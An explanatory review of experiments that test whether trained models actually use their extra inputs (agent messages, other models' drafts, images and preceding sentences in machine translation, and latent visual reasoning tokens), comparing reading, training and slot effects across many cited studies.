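Many studies still use weaker tests of whether agents rely on messages. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by the gain in reward when communication is enabled. It also gives a suggestive example from a hunting game, in which an agent that cannot see the prey turns towards it right after a teammate's broadcast.

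Switching off the message channel between trained agents is an unreliable test of whether communication helped them. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents may fail when all messages become zero, even if the messages contained nothing useful. To compare how much communication helps under different methods, they recommend training agents from scratch with each method, both with and without a channel.

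### Agents that depend on their messages

The receivers in the matrix games did not need messages because they saw everything relevant themselves. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) studied receivers that depend on messages in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MARL-CPC, trains agents to produce messages from which the team can reconstruct what each member observed, whether or not this earns the sender a reward.

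In the first MARL-CPC task, a hidden state is either left or right, and only one of two agents sees it. Each agent then names a side and earns 1 if it is correct and −0.1 if it is wrong. Without communication, the uninformed agent can only guess, which earns it 0.45 on average, so the pair can expect at most 1.45. Agents trained with MARL-CPC came close to 2. This reward alone proves that the uninformed agent used the message, because better training could not take a pair above 1.45 without it. A gain over a comparison team would be weaker evidence, because that team might have learned badly.

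In the second task, one agent sees where a reward is buried in a 4×4 grid but earns nothing itself. The other moves around the grid and digs without seeing the location. Yoshida and Taniguchi took trained agents from both tasks and replaced their messages with random ones or with zeros, in 100 trials each. Both replacements significantly reduced performance. A normal message is a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the message, so the agents had never received all zeros in training. The random messages are better evidence that the agents relied on the messages, because each was one they could have received in training.

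Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels* that even a message full of zeros can be informative. They cut pictures of handwritten digits into four parts and gave one part to each of four agents. Each agent sent a message and then had to name the digit. The channel had eight slots, and messages that collided in a slot were lost. Each agent could choose a message size of 0, 1, 2 or 4.

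Weil and colleagues trained four versions of their agents. Agents without messages named the digit correctly 81.7% of the time, and agents that learned both the size and the content of their messages reached about 91.5%. Two versions fell in between: agents that learned the content but sent messages of random size, and agents that learned the size but sent only zeros. Of these two, the agents that sent only zeros did better. Receivers could see the size of each message, so with four possible sizes, a message could convey up to two bits through its size alone. To make a message uninformative, an experimenter has to neutralise everything the sender can vary, including the message's length and whether it arrives at all. Because Weil and colleagues trained each version separately, their comparison measures how much agents benefit from having messages, not how much a trained agent uses them.

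They also measured signaling and listening in the full version. When they reduced an unlimited channel to eight slots, the listening score fell from 0.26 to 0.14, while the signaling score rose from 0.66 to 0.83. The average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.83. So signaling can rise while listening falls, even among agents that clearly communicate.

Replacing messages can also show which part of a message matters. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues trained agents to reach separate goals in a maze without colliding. The agents exchange four rounds of messages before every move. Each message contains a learned summary and the sender's *intent*, which is a provisional choice of move. The intent starts out random, and the sender revises it in every round.

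With the weights fixed, removing the summary from the messages reduced the success rate only a little, but removing the intent reduced it sharply in large teams. Sending the initial random intent in every round lowered the success rate about as much as sending none, even though each sender kept revising its own intent. The receivers therefore rely on the revisions. Shuffling the messages among the agents also reduced the success rate sharply. Vyaltsev and colleagues note that these tests measure reliance rather than benefit.

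### Teams of language models

Language models can also work in teams, with one model drafting an answer and another finishing it. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of the safety of such teams, notes that comparing one agent with several cannot isolate the effect of their messages. Its remedy is to record the first agent's work once, reuse it unchanged, and vary only what reaches the second agent, while keeping computing budgets equal.

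Some newer systems pass on the sender's internal values instead of text. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested systems that relay the *key-value cache*, the values a language model stores for the text it has processed. In one test, the sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache about irrelevant pairs, it did about as well as chance (25%). With the cache from another question, it was right only 11% of the time and gave the correct answer to that other question about 64% of the time.

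On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver is given the whole question, the same swap made almost no difference. For the Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 2.8 percentage points, the gain that the system's designers had reported. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, substituting another question's cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, within the margin of error, but substituting a cache of zeros lowered it by 14.7. Someone who had tested only zeros might have concluded that the receiver relied heavily on information about the question from the sender. The gap between the two results could arise because zeros disrupt the receiver or because any well-formed cache helps in some general way.

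Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted the measures of signaling, listening and causal influence to such systems. They also split the effect of a message on accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{right}-\text{none}=(\text{other}-\text{none})+(\text{right}-\text{other})$$

where each term is the receiver's accuracy with the right message, with a message from another problem, or with none. For a model with 4 billion parameters on 60 competition mathematics problems, the message raised accuracy by 15.00 points. Of these, 8.33 remained with a message from another problem, and 6.67 depended on having the right one. On easier arithmetic problems the total was −1.00, made up of −6.17 and +5.17. In that case the right message was better than a wrong one but no better than silence, so the positive second part mostly reflects the harm that wrong messages do.

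Wrong messages did even more harm in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026). Two models each received one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver answered correctly 72.6% of the time without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The reading effect is therefore 34.0 points, but the benefit is only 8.2. Gazzaev and colleagues trained only the parts that write and read the messages, so the receiver without a message is the original model. After learning to rely on messages, the receiver scores 25.8 points below that model when they are wrong.

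Gazzaev and colleagues also tested whether answers depend on the content of a message. In another task, a receiver had to get a code from a table that only its partner could see. When the researchers changed the entry in the partner's table, the receiver gave the new code every time.

Ordinary text messages can have as strong an influence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave receiving models their own evidence for each question, such as retrieved passages or a database description. They also either hid another model's draft answer, showed it unchanged, or showed it with its conclusion reversed. In all 11 combinations of model and task where they tried the reversal, making a correct conclusion wrong lowered the receiver's accuracy, and correcting a wrong one raised it.

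The receivers could answer 2,667 questions from their own evidence, but seeing the draft turned 297 of those correct answers (11.1%) into wrong ones. The share reached 32% for one combination of model and task. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these cases and found that in 77 the receiver had adopted the draft's own wrong answer. A second attempt without the draft caused far fewer such changes, so rethinking alone does not explain them. Labeling the draft as unverified did not help, and neither did telling the receiver to put its evidence first.

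Drafts also corrected many answers, so the average gain was close to zero for receivers with their own evidence, even though they used the drafts. The agents in the matrix games also had little to gain from messages, but they had learned to ignore them, whereas the language models kept following theirs. Gong and colleagues found that hiding the draft raised scores by up to 10.9 points when the draft was wrong but lowered them by more than 20 points when it was right. A filter for bad drafts would therefore have to be fairly accurate to be worth using. On a task of writing database queries, about two-thirds of the drafts it removed would have to be wrong for the gains to offset the losses.

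## Images and surrounding sentences in machine translation

A translation model can be given extra input along with the sentence it translates, either a picture of the scene the sentence describes or the sentences that come before it. Researchers have reported higher scores with each kind of input, but in later tests, many of the trained models translated just as well with the wrong picture or earlier sentence.

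In principle, both images and surrounding sentences could resolve ambiguities in translation. German has one word for a wall inside a building (*Wand*) and another for a wall outside (*Mauer*), and a picture can show which kind a caption refers to. English "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* depending on the gender of the German noun it stands for, and that noun is often in an earlier sentence.

Most of the experiments with images use Multi30K, a collection of about 30,000 English photo captions with translations into German, French and Czech. The usual metrics, BLEU and Meteor, score a model's output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation.

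### Translating with the wrong picture

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, 2018) tested three trained systems with their weights fixed. Each system translated 1,014 captions into German, first with the right pictures and then with the pictures shuffled among the captions. The table gives the Meteor scores, with the score for wrong pictures averaged over five shuffles.

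| How the picture enters the system | Right picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| It rescales the representations of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| It sets the starting state of the part that writes the translation | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| The system attends to regions of the picture as it writes | 55.0 | 53.3 |

The losses of the second and third systems are statistically significant, though the second system's loss is tiny. Elliott also measured how much probability each system gave to the human translation. By that measure, only the first and third systems were sensitive to the picture. Only the third passed both tests, which may be why Elliott reports one sensitive system in the abstract but two in the paper. The third system also had the lowest Meteor score, so a ranking by Meteor alone would have put the system that relied most on pictures last.

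Elliott suspected that models gain little from the pictures because of the data they are trained on. The German translators of Multi30K worked without seeing the pictures. In an earlier study, Elliott and two colleagues had checked the German evaluation data against the pictures, and only 13% of it needed a correction.

### Hiding words from the model

If models don't use pictures because the captions are sufficient, pictures should start to matter when words are missing. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) by replacing words in the English captions with a placeholder during both training and testing. They hid either the colour words (about 3% of words), the main nouns for visible things (26%), or everything after the first few words.

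With complete captions, the text-only model scored 70.6 Meteor in French and the three models with pictures scored 70.7 to 70.9, which is not significantly different. With the nouns hidden, pictures raised the score by 3.4 to 4.2 points. Giving the same trained models wrong pictures lowered their scores by 6.5 to 9.7 points, to well below the text-only model's score. In the 247 test captions with hidden colours, the models that attended to the picture got 44.5% of the colours right, compared with 32.5% for the text-only model.

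Caglayan and colleagues also trained some models on wrong pictures from the start. For one of their designs this supplies all the scores needed to split the gain into reading, training and slot effects:

| Words left in the caption | Total gain | Reading effect | Training effect | Slot effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 3.7 | 6.4 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| First 6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| First 12 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
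| First 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The average caption has 12 words. The reading effect shrinks from 6.4 points to 0.7 as more of the text becomes visible. The training effect is negative, as it was for the maze agent that had learned to follow its sensor. The slot effect is close to zero throughout, so just having a picture channel did not help these models.

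### A gate that closes

Shuffling pictures shows whether a model responds to them but not what happened in training. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built models in which one could read off the picture's influence directly. Let H_text be the model's representation of the English sentence, with d numbers for each word, and let E(z) be a summary of picture z, also with d numbers. The model computes a *gate* Λ, which has an entry between 0 and 1 for every number in H_text, and uses it to mix in the picture:

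$$\Lambda=\text{sigmoid}\big(W\,E(z)+U\,H_{\text{text}}\big),\qquad H=H_{\text{text}}+\Lambda\odot E(z)$$

W and U are trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The model generates the translation from H, so a picture can't influence the translation if every entry of Λ is zero.

The average gate was above 0.5 at the start of training, fell to about 0.48 after the first pass through the data, and then gradually fell to almost zero. In the finished English–German model it averaged 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ on the 2016 test set, and no entry on any test set was above 10⁻¹⁰, so this model does not use its pictures. It still scored 41.96 BLEU on the 2016 test set, compared with 41.02 for the same network without pictures.

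Wu and colleagues then trained the model again with random numbers in place of the picture summaries, and it scored 41.53 BLEU. They repeated the comparison across three picture-based designs, two target languages and three test sets, 18 combinations in all. Models with pictures scored higher than the text-only model in 14 of these, and models with random numbers did so in 13. Pictures scored higher than random numbers in ten and lower in eight. On average, pictures added 0.26 BLEU to the text-only score and random numbers added 0.24.

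One of the three designs, Imagination, learns to reconstruct the picture from the sentence as a second task during training. It doesn't use a picture when it translates, so any gain must come from training.

Wu and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation. The 29,000 training captions are mostly short and repetitive, so a network can easily memorise them, and noise makes this harder. The usual remedy for memorisation is *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update and needs no extra input. When Wu and colleagues tuned the weight decay of the text-only model, it matched or beat the models with pictures. Training with pictures or noise also produced smaller weights, which fits this explanation. Their overall size was 97.7% of the text-only model's with pictures and 95.2% with noise.

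Network size affected the score more than any of this. The standard text-only model, with 49.1 million weights, scored 38.33, and a text-only version with 2.6 million scored 41.02. Someone who compared the small picture model with the standard text-only one would have credited the pictures with 3.6 points instead of 0.9.

The reason the gate starts open is less certain. The picture summaries come from a network already trained to recognise objects, whereas the part that reads the sentence starts from random weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pictures are therefore more useful than the text at first, and lose their value as the model gets better at reading the text. One could test this by replacing the pictures with noise after the first few passes through the data.

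### The score that nobody measured

For the gated model on the 2016 German test set, V(1,1) is 41.96, V(0,0) is 41.53 and V* is 41.02. The slot effect, V(0,0) − V*, is therefore 0.51. The remaining 0.43, V(1,1) − V(0,0), combines the reading effect and the training effect. Separating them requires V(1,0), the score of the model trained on pictures when it receives noise or wrong pictures, which Wu and colleagues did not measure. Since the gate is closed, the reading effect must be practically zero, so the training effect would account for the 0.43. That difference may be due to chance, because on another German test set the model trained on noise scored 0.83 higher than the one trained on pictures.

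Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, made the missing measurement. They retrained the same gated design five times and got scores of 40.53 without pictures and 41.22 with them. When they gave the finished models the wrong pictures, the score rose by 0.01. None of the 0.69 gain therefore depended on the models having the right pictures when translating. They did not train a version on noise, so it is unknown how much of the gain noise would also have produced.

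The slot effect in these models is harder to establish than the absence of a reading effect. Caglayan and colleagues found no slot effect, but their networks had a different design and stronger *dropout*, a form of regularisation that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. If noise in the picture channel helps by preventing memorisation, a network that is already regularised enough should gain little from it.

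### Captions that need a picture

Wu and colleagues also repeated their comparison after hiding every word that occurs more than 30 times in Multi30K, except function words such as "the". This removed about 45% of the text. They tested the gated model and a second model, which looks up five related pictures in a collection for each sentence.

| BLEU with common words hidden | Gated model | Model that looks up pictures |
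|---|---|---|
| With pictures | 14.79 | 16.67 |
| With noise | 11.40 | 12.08 |

The text-only model scored 11.39, or 11.66 with weight decay. Regularisation, whether by noise or by weight decay, now barely helps because it cannot supply missing words. Images add 3.4 and 5.3 points.

Gate values in this experiment can mislead if read too literally. In the model that looks up pictures, the average gate was 0.011 with pictures and 0.010 with noise, although the model scored 4.6 points higher with pictures. A gate that is zero everywhere rules out use, but a slightly open gate doesn't show whether the information it lets in is valuable.

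Li, Ataman and Sennrich looked for a more natural way than hiding words to make captions depend on their pictures. They took English captions that mention a person only by a gendered pronoun or a neutral noun, and had a commercial system translate them into Turkish, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". They then trained models to translate the captions back into English, where the picture is often the only evidence for choosing between "his" and "her". With about 90,000 such captions, the gated model produced a pronoun of the right gender in 80.9% of cases, against 73.9% for a model without pictures. When the gated model was given the wrong pictures, its accuracy fell to 64.4%.

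So the model design used its pictures here, although it did not use them on Multi30K. The reading effect, at 16.5 points, is larger than the benefit of 7.0 because a wrong picture may show a person of the other sex and mislead a model that uses pictures.

They also made a Turkish version of Multi30K, where gendered pronouns are rare. Adding pictures raised the share of correct pronouns from 67.0% to 72.2%, but replacing them with the wrong pictures lowered it by only 0.5 points. Pictures could show which pronoun is correct, yet the improvement may have little to do with the model using them.

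Ambiguous test sentences alone also don't make a model use the picture. Li, Ataman and Sennrich took models trained on the ordinary English–German Multi30K and tested them on captions chosen for their ambiguous verbs. Wrong pictures still made no substantial difference. Some of the verb senses are rare or absent in Multi30K, which would make the test hard for any model trained on it, but the simplest explanation is that a network that didn't need pictures during training doesn't start using them when a test sentence requires one.

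Randomly hiding words in training can make a model use its pictures more but translate slightly worse. In a second design, which places the picture's values alongside those of the text, hiding words increased the drop in score from using wrong pictures on the Turkish Multi30K from 0.25 to 0.90 BLEU, while the score with the right pictures fell from 51.34 to 50.81.

### The preceding sentence as a source of noise

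The same doubts arose about text. Many *context-aware* translation models have a second encoder, which reads the preceding sentence while the first reads the sentence to translate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, trained such models with three different things in the second encoder: the real preceding sentence, words drawn at random, or one fixed sentence that never changed. The BLEU scores are for one of their two designs, with weak dropout (0.1) and stronger dropout (0.3):

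| Second encoder | English–German, 0.1 | English–German, 0.3 | Chinese–English, 0.1 | Chinese–English, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 30.2 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Preceding sentence | 29.4 | 30.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Random words | 29.6 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Fixed sentence | 29.5 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 20.0 |

Random words were at least as good as the real sentence in every column. For Chinese, giving the comparison model suitable dropout also cut the benefit from 1.4 points to 0.1.

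Li, Liu and colleagues then disconnected the second encoder in the trained English–German models with dropout at 0.3. The score rose from 30.7 to 31.1 for the model trained on real context, and from 31.1 to 31.3 for the one trained on random words. If the disconnected encoder is used as the uninformative condition, the gain of 0.5 over the model without context consists of a reading effect of −0.4, a training effect of −0.2 and a slot effect of 1.1. In their other design, the gain was 0.8, with a reading effect of 0.0, a training effect of 0.2 and a slot effect of 0.6. The slot effect is the largest part in both designs, but the scores were reported without margins of error, so the small parts could be chance.

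Their explanation is that the second encoder generates noise, which makes the training more robust. To support this, they removed the second encoder and added random numbers to the output of the first one during training. This raised the English–German score from 30.2 to 30.9. Adding real context as well gave no further improvement. For Chinese–English, the advantage of noise gradually shrank as the data sets grew from half a million to five million sentence pairs, which is what one would expect if noise prevents memorisation.

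The fixed sentence fits this account less well because it is the same for every example, so any variation has to come from elsewhere in the network, such as the dropout. Another possible cause is extra training, since the models with a second encoder started from a finished sentence-level model and were then trained further. In an earlier comparison, a model trained in a single stage with a fully separate second encoder scored 28.5, while the model without one scored 28.9. The gain remained when Li, Liu and colleagues disconnected the second encoder, so it came from changes that the additional training made to the rest of the network, whatever caused those changes.

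### A dispute about pronouns

BLEU gives little weight to a single word, so a model could translate pronouns better without its score changing much. Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, used this to question the noise explanation. They trained one of the two-encoder designs on 2.2 million English–German sentence pairs, with either the two preceding sentences or two random sentences as context. They tested the models on ContraPro, a set of 12,000 sentences containing "it", where a model has to give the correct German translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong pronoun.

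Both models chose the right pronoun in 46% of cases. Appicharla and colleagues conclude that even the model trained on random context had learned how sentences in a document relate, which it could not have done from noise alone.

The result fits better with the view that neither model uses its context. Other researchers' models with no context at all do about as well on ContraPro: Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, report 43% for a small one and 47% for a large one. The breakdown by distance, counted in sentences between the pronoun and its noun, points the same way:

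| Context in training | Same sentence | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preceding sentences | 71% | 36% | 45% | 48% | 62% |
| Two random sentences | 70% | 36% | 46% | 49% | 68% |

Both models see only the two preceding sentences at test time, yet they do better when the noun is further back than when it is in one of those sentences. This suggests that they are not finding the noun there. Both models also choose *es* far too often. They are right more than 80% of the time when the correct pronoun is *es*, but only about 20% of the time when it is *er*.

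A second experiment by Appicharla and colleagues counts against the idea that the content of the context doesn't matter. They filled the context encoder with a copy of the sentence to translate. On news text, the model trained on real context fell from 22.9 to 16.9 BLEU, and the one trained on random context fell from 22.7 to 14.1. Swapping the preceding sentences for random ones changed neither model's score. So the context can affect the translation a great deal, and these models use it in the sense that they respond to changes in its content, but they don't extract anything helpful from the correct preceding sentences.

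### Measuring what the context adds

Tests such as ContraPro cover only the phenomena that somebody thought to include. Fernandes and colleagues wanted a measure that covers every way in which context might help, and proposed *conditional cross-mutual information* (CXMI). It compares how well a model predicts the human translation Y of a source sentence X with and without the context C:

$$\text{CXMI}(C\to Y\mid X)=H_{q_A}(Y\mid X)-H_{q_C}(Y\mid X,C)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q_C(y_i\mid x_i,C_i)}{q_A(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

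Here q_A is a model without context, q_C is a model with context, and H is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the human translation. If a translation has a probability of 0.02 without context and 0.03 with it, that sentence contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41.

The formula allows q_A and q_C to be two separately trained models. CXMI would then measure benefit in log-probability instead of BLEU, and it would include the effects of every difference between the two training runs, such as regularisation by the context encoder. Fernandes and colleagues therefore use the same model for both (q_A = q_C), so the weights are the same with and without context, and CXMI measures only the effect of reading the context.

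The single model must have learned to translate both with and without context. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, gave preceding sentences to a model trained only on single sentences. Its English–German score fell from 23.2 BLEU to 3.5, and its CXMI was −2.1. The negative CXMI reflects the model's failure to handle unfamiliar input, so it doesn't measure how useful the context is. Fernandes and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly varying the number of context sentences during training.

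CXMI can be negative, unlike true mutual information, because a model may predict worse with context than without it. Like other scores, it can be zero even when context changes the model's behaviour, if the gains on some sentences cancel the losses on others.

In English–German translation, Fernandes and colleagues found that the first context sentence added the most information and later ones added little. Preceding sentences of the German translation added more than those of the English source. A large model pretrained on 82 million sentence pairs gained almost no information from the English context. For individual sentences, CXMI correlated at about 0.37 with whether context corrected the pronoun, so the two measures only partly agree.

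Their pronoun results are much clearer than their BLEU scores. The models with joined context receive earlier sentences as part of the same text:

| Model | BLEU | Pronouns correct |
|---|---|---|
| Large, no context | 35.10 | 46.6% |
| Large, preceding German sentence joined on | 35.22 | 76.8% |
| Large, preceding English and German sentences joined on | 34.47 | 80.3% |
| Small, no context | 26.36 | 43.0% |
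| Small, separate context encoder | 26.64 | 42.9% |

Context raises the large models' pronoun accuracy by 30 points, but one gains 0.12 BLEU and the other loses 0.63. The small model with a separate encoder gains 0.28 BLEU but doesn't translate pronouns any more accurately. If the context models were ranked by BLEU gain, this small model would come first, even though it doesn't use its context for pronouns.

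Fernandes and colleagues also increased the use of context by replacing some words of the current sentence with a placeholder during training, while leaving the context intact. This raised CXMI, and in the small model with a separate encoder it raised pronoun accuracy from 42.9% to 47.6%. It also improved the small models without context by up to 0.9 BLEU, more than they gained from adding context, so part of its effect is again ordinary regularisation.

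### Right, random and missing context

Mohammed and Niculae compared three conditions in the same finished models: the correct context, random words as context, and no context. The models had practised with anything from zero to five preceding sentences. For English–German:

| Model | BLEU, random | BLEU, correct | BLEU, none | Pronouns, correct context | Pronouns, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
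| Context joined to the sentence | 20.2 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 58% | 45% |
| Separate encoders for context | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 43% | 43% |

A model trained only on single sentences scored 23.2 BLEU and got 42% of the pronouns right. The model with separate encoders therefore has a benefit of 0.5 BLEU, the larger of the two benefits, but no measurable reading effect. Mohammed and Niculae tested only one model with separate encoders and do not claim that all such models behave this way.

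The joined model scores 23.3 with the correct context, 20.2 with random words in its place, and 23.4 with no context. They take the drop from 23.3 to 20.2 as a sign that the model uses the correct context. The drop does show that the model responds to its context, but removing the context entirely doesn't lower the score, so the 3.1 points are lost because the random words do harm, not because the right ones are missing. The pronoun test is better evidence that the model uses the correct context, since its score rises from 45% to 58% when it receives the real preceding sentences.

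Mohammed and Niculae also used an attribution method, which traces how much each input word contributes to an output word. When the joined model chose a pronoun, 78% of the contribution came from the context, compared with 2% in the model with separate encoders. But a large contribution from an input doesn't show that the model benefits from it. The highest figure, 90%, came from the single-sentence model, which could hardly translate at all with context attached.

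Large language models routinely process long texts. In a second paper, *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024), Mohammed and Niculae gave nine of them altered and random document context. The language models translated documents better than the older kind of translation model, but this advantage did not extend to pronouns.

### Pictures and larger models

Pictures help translation less when the text model is stronger. In *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT*, Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) started with a model already trained on 49.6 million sentence pairs between English and Indian languages, then trained it further on picture captions in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. With text alone, it averaged 49.08 BLEU on the ordinary test set and 48.42 on a set of captions with ambiguous words. Four versions with pictures scored between 48.77 and 49.18 on the ordinary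 set and between 47.67 and 47.98 on the ambiguous one. Pictures thus didn't help even when words were ambiguous, perhaps because the rest of the caption often makes the meaning clear.

They then corrupted the English text as social media posts do, dropping articles, vowels and doubled letters. With light corruption, the best version with pictures averaged 46.54 on the ordinary test set, compared with 45.67 for text alone. The other three versions with pictures were at or below the text-only score. On corrupted text, the models with pictures kept a slight advantage even when the pictures were random. Wu and colleagues had found the same pattern with noise.

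Results differ for models built on recent language models. *Memory Reviving, Continuing Learning and Beyond* (2025) attached pictures to four pretrained language models and tested them on CoMMuTE, a set of sentences whose ambiguity only a picture can settle. The two models that generate text with a decoder alone, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.2, did noticeably worse when their pictures were missing. For the two older designs, which have a separate encoder, pictures seemed to act more as a disturbance. Success on CoMMuTE may not carry over to other material. According to *ImgMT* (2026), Guerra and Khrapunova (2026) found that relevant pictures help on CoMMuTE but not consistently in other fields, such as technical documents with figures.

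A model can also use a picture but use it poorly. For *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) collected 2,500 English sentences that two language models had judged ambiguous without the picture, and checked whether translations into Chinese resolved the ambiguity. Qwen3.5-27B, a recent model that reads both text and images, resolved every ambiguity in only 46.5% of the test sentences. It and another recent model did worst on collective nouns, which must be made specific in Chinese according to what the picture shows. They got at most 16% of those sentences right.

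BLEU still measures such failures poorly. Pan and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on ordinary translations and the other on translations with written-out reasoning about the picture. On new sentences of the kind used in training, the reasoning version resolved slightly more of the ambiguities but scored lower in BLEU, at 51.10 against 55.31. On collective nouns, which neither version had trained on as a separate type, the reasoning version resolved the ambiguity in 32.6% of sentences and the ordinary version in 14.9%, but their BLEU scores differed by only 1.3 points.

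Whether a translator needs the picture depends on the text, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a practical method on this in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* They sorted about 3,000 sentences into three groups: those with no ambiguity ("The speed limit is 30"), those with an ambiguity that the sentence itself resolves ("He sat on the bank of the river"), and those with an ambiguity that only the picture can resolve ("He is holding a bat"). They then trained a small network to predict from the text alone whether a sentence belongs to the third group. The translator receives pictures only for the sentences that the network places in that group.

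The same model, with the same weights and instructions, translates with and without a picture, so comparing the two is a test-time intervention. Most of the gain from pictures was in the sentences that needed them, and the system translated about as well as one that always uses a picture, while processing far fewer pictures. However, it is uncertain which sentences need a picture. Two language models independently labeled whether the text was sufficient, and they agreed on 79% of the sentences.

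## Hidden visual reasoning tokens

Before answering a question about an image, some recent models generate a few vectors as extra input for themselves. These vectors are meant to serve as a mental picture, such as an enlarged detail or a rotated shape. Their developers report that these models are more accurate than ordinary ones. But when other researchers replaced the vectors in the trained models, accuracy usually stayed about the same.

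### How the vectors work

At each step, an ordinary language model turns its last internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. The newer models can also produce a marker that opens a hidden block. Inside the block, the model feeds its internal state straight back in instead of turning it into a word. After a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12, another marker closes the block and the model goes back to writing text. Researchers call the internal states in the block *latent tokens*.

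Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe how such models learn. Each training example has a picture, a question and an intermediate image, which is usually the part of the picture that the question is about. In the simplest versions, an image encoder with fixed weights converts the intermediate image into K target vectors, z*. The model learns to write the right text y and to produce vectors ẑ that are close to the targets:

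$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},z,x)+\gamma\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k,z_k^*)$$

Here x is the picture with its question, ℓ measures distance, and γ sets the weight of the match. Most of these models receive the correct vectors (z = z*) while they learn to write the text. A later stage, often reinforcement learning, drops the second term, and the model uses its own vectors (z = ẑ).

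The makers of two such models, LVR and Monet, reported scores of 81.7% and 83.3% on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large pictures. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 76.4% in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so the gains were about 10 and 13 questions. When *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) evaluated all three models, the original scored 79.6%, LVR 81.2% and Monet 79.1%, so LVR's gain was smaller and Monet's disappeared. On BLINK, a collection of visual perception tasks, LVR and Monet both did worse than the original model.

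### Four replacements

Viveiros and colleagues tested LVR, Monet and two similar models, ILVR and LanteRn, without changing their weights. They replaced each model's vectors with the correctly encoded region of an unrelated image, with zeros, or with random noise. In a fourth condition, they closed the hidden block as soon as it opened, which removed both the vectors and the extra computation. The table gives percentage accuracy on BLINK, then on V\*. SFT marks a version after supervised fine-tuning, and RL marks a version after reinforcement learning.

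| Model | Own vectors | Another image's region | Zeros | Noise | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63 / 63 | 59 / 61 | 61 / 65 | 62 / 60 | 60 / 46 |
| LVR | 68 / 80 | 70 / 81 | 76 / 80 | 75 / 81 | 73 / 81 |
| LanteRn (SFT) | 65 / 63 | 65 / 63 | 62 / 60 | 65 / 64 | 65 / 62 |
| LanteRn (RL) | 65 / 72 | 67 / 71 | 66 / 70 | 67 / 70 | 65 / 71 |
| Monet (SFT) | 60 / 75 | 59 / 77 | 50 / 77 | 57 / 76 | 57 / 78 |
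| Monet (RL) | 63 / 82 | 61 / 79 | 64 / 80 | 61 / 80 | 60 / 78 |

For every model on both benchmarks, at least one replacement either raises accuracy or keeps it within two points of the original. Viveiros and colleagues argue that one such replacement is enough, because it shows the model can reach the same accuracy without the information in its own vectors.

The argument is sound, but picking the best of four replacements makes a lucky score more likely. Their BLINK test has only 265 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points. Choosing one replacement in advance is safer, and the obvious choice is a region from another image, since it resembles the vectors used in training. Across the 12 comparisons, this replacement changes accuracy by between −4 and +2 points, with an average of −0.5, so the conclusion still holds.

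However, these scores do not show how many individual answers changed.

### When zeros do great damage

Some replacements greatly lowered accuracy. On VisCoT, the data set that supplied most of Monet's training examples, Monet (SFT) fell from 76% to 41% when zeros replaced its vectors. Missing information cannot explain this drop, because the same model scored 78% when it skipped the vectors. On GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, it fell from 70% to 42% with noise, 34% with zeros and 33% without vectors. It stayed at 70% with a region from another image, even though that region contains no information about the question either. The model evidently needs something in the block that resembles its usual vectors, whatever picture they describe.

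*Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) reports an even clearer case in CoVT, a model whose vectors summarise the output of several specialised vision systems. On two-dimensional spatial questions, CoVT scored 76.3% with its own vectors, 59.0% with zeros and 21.4% with plain random noise. It scored 74.7% with noise that had the same statistical distribution as its own vectors.

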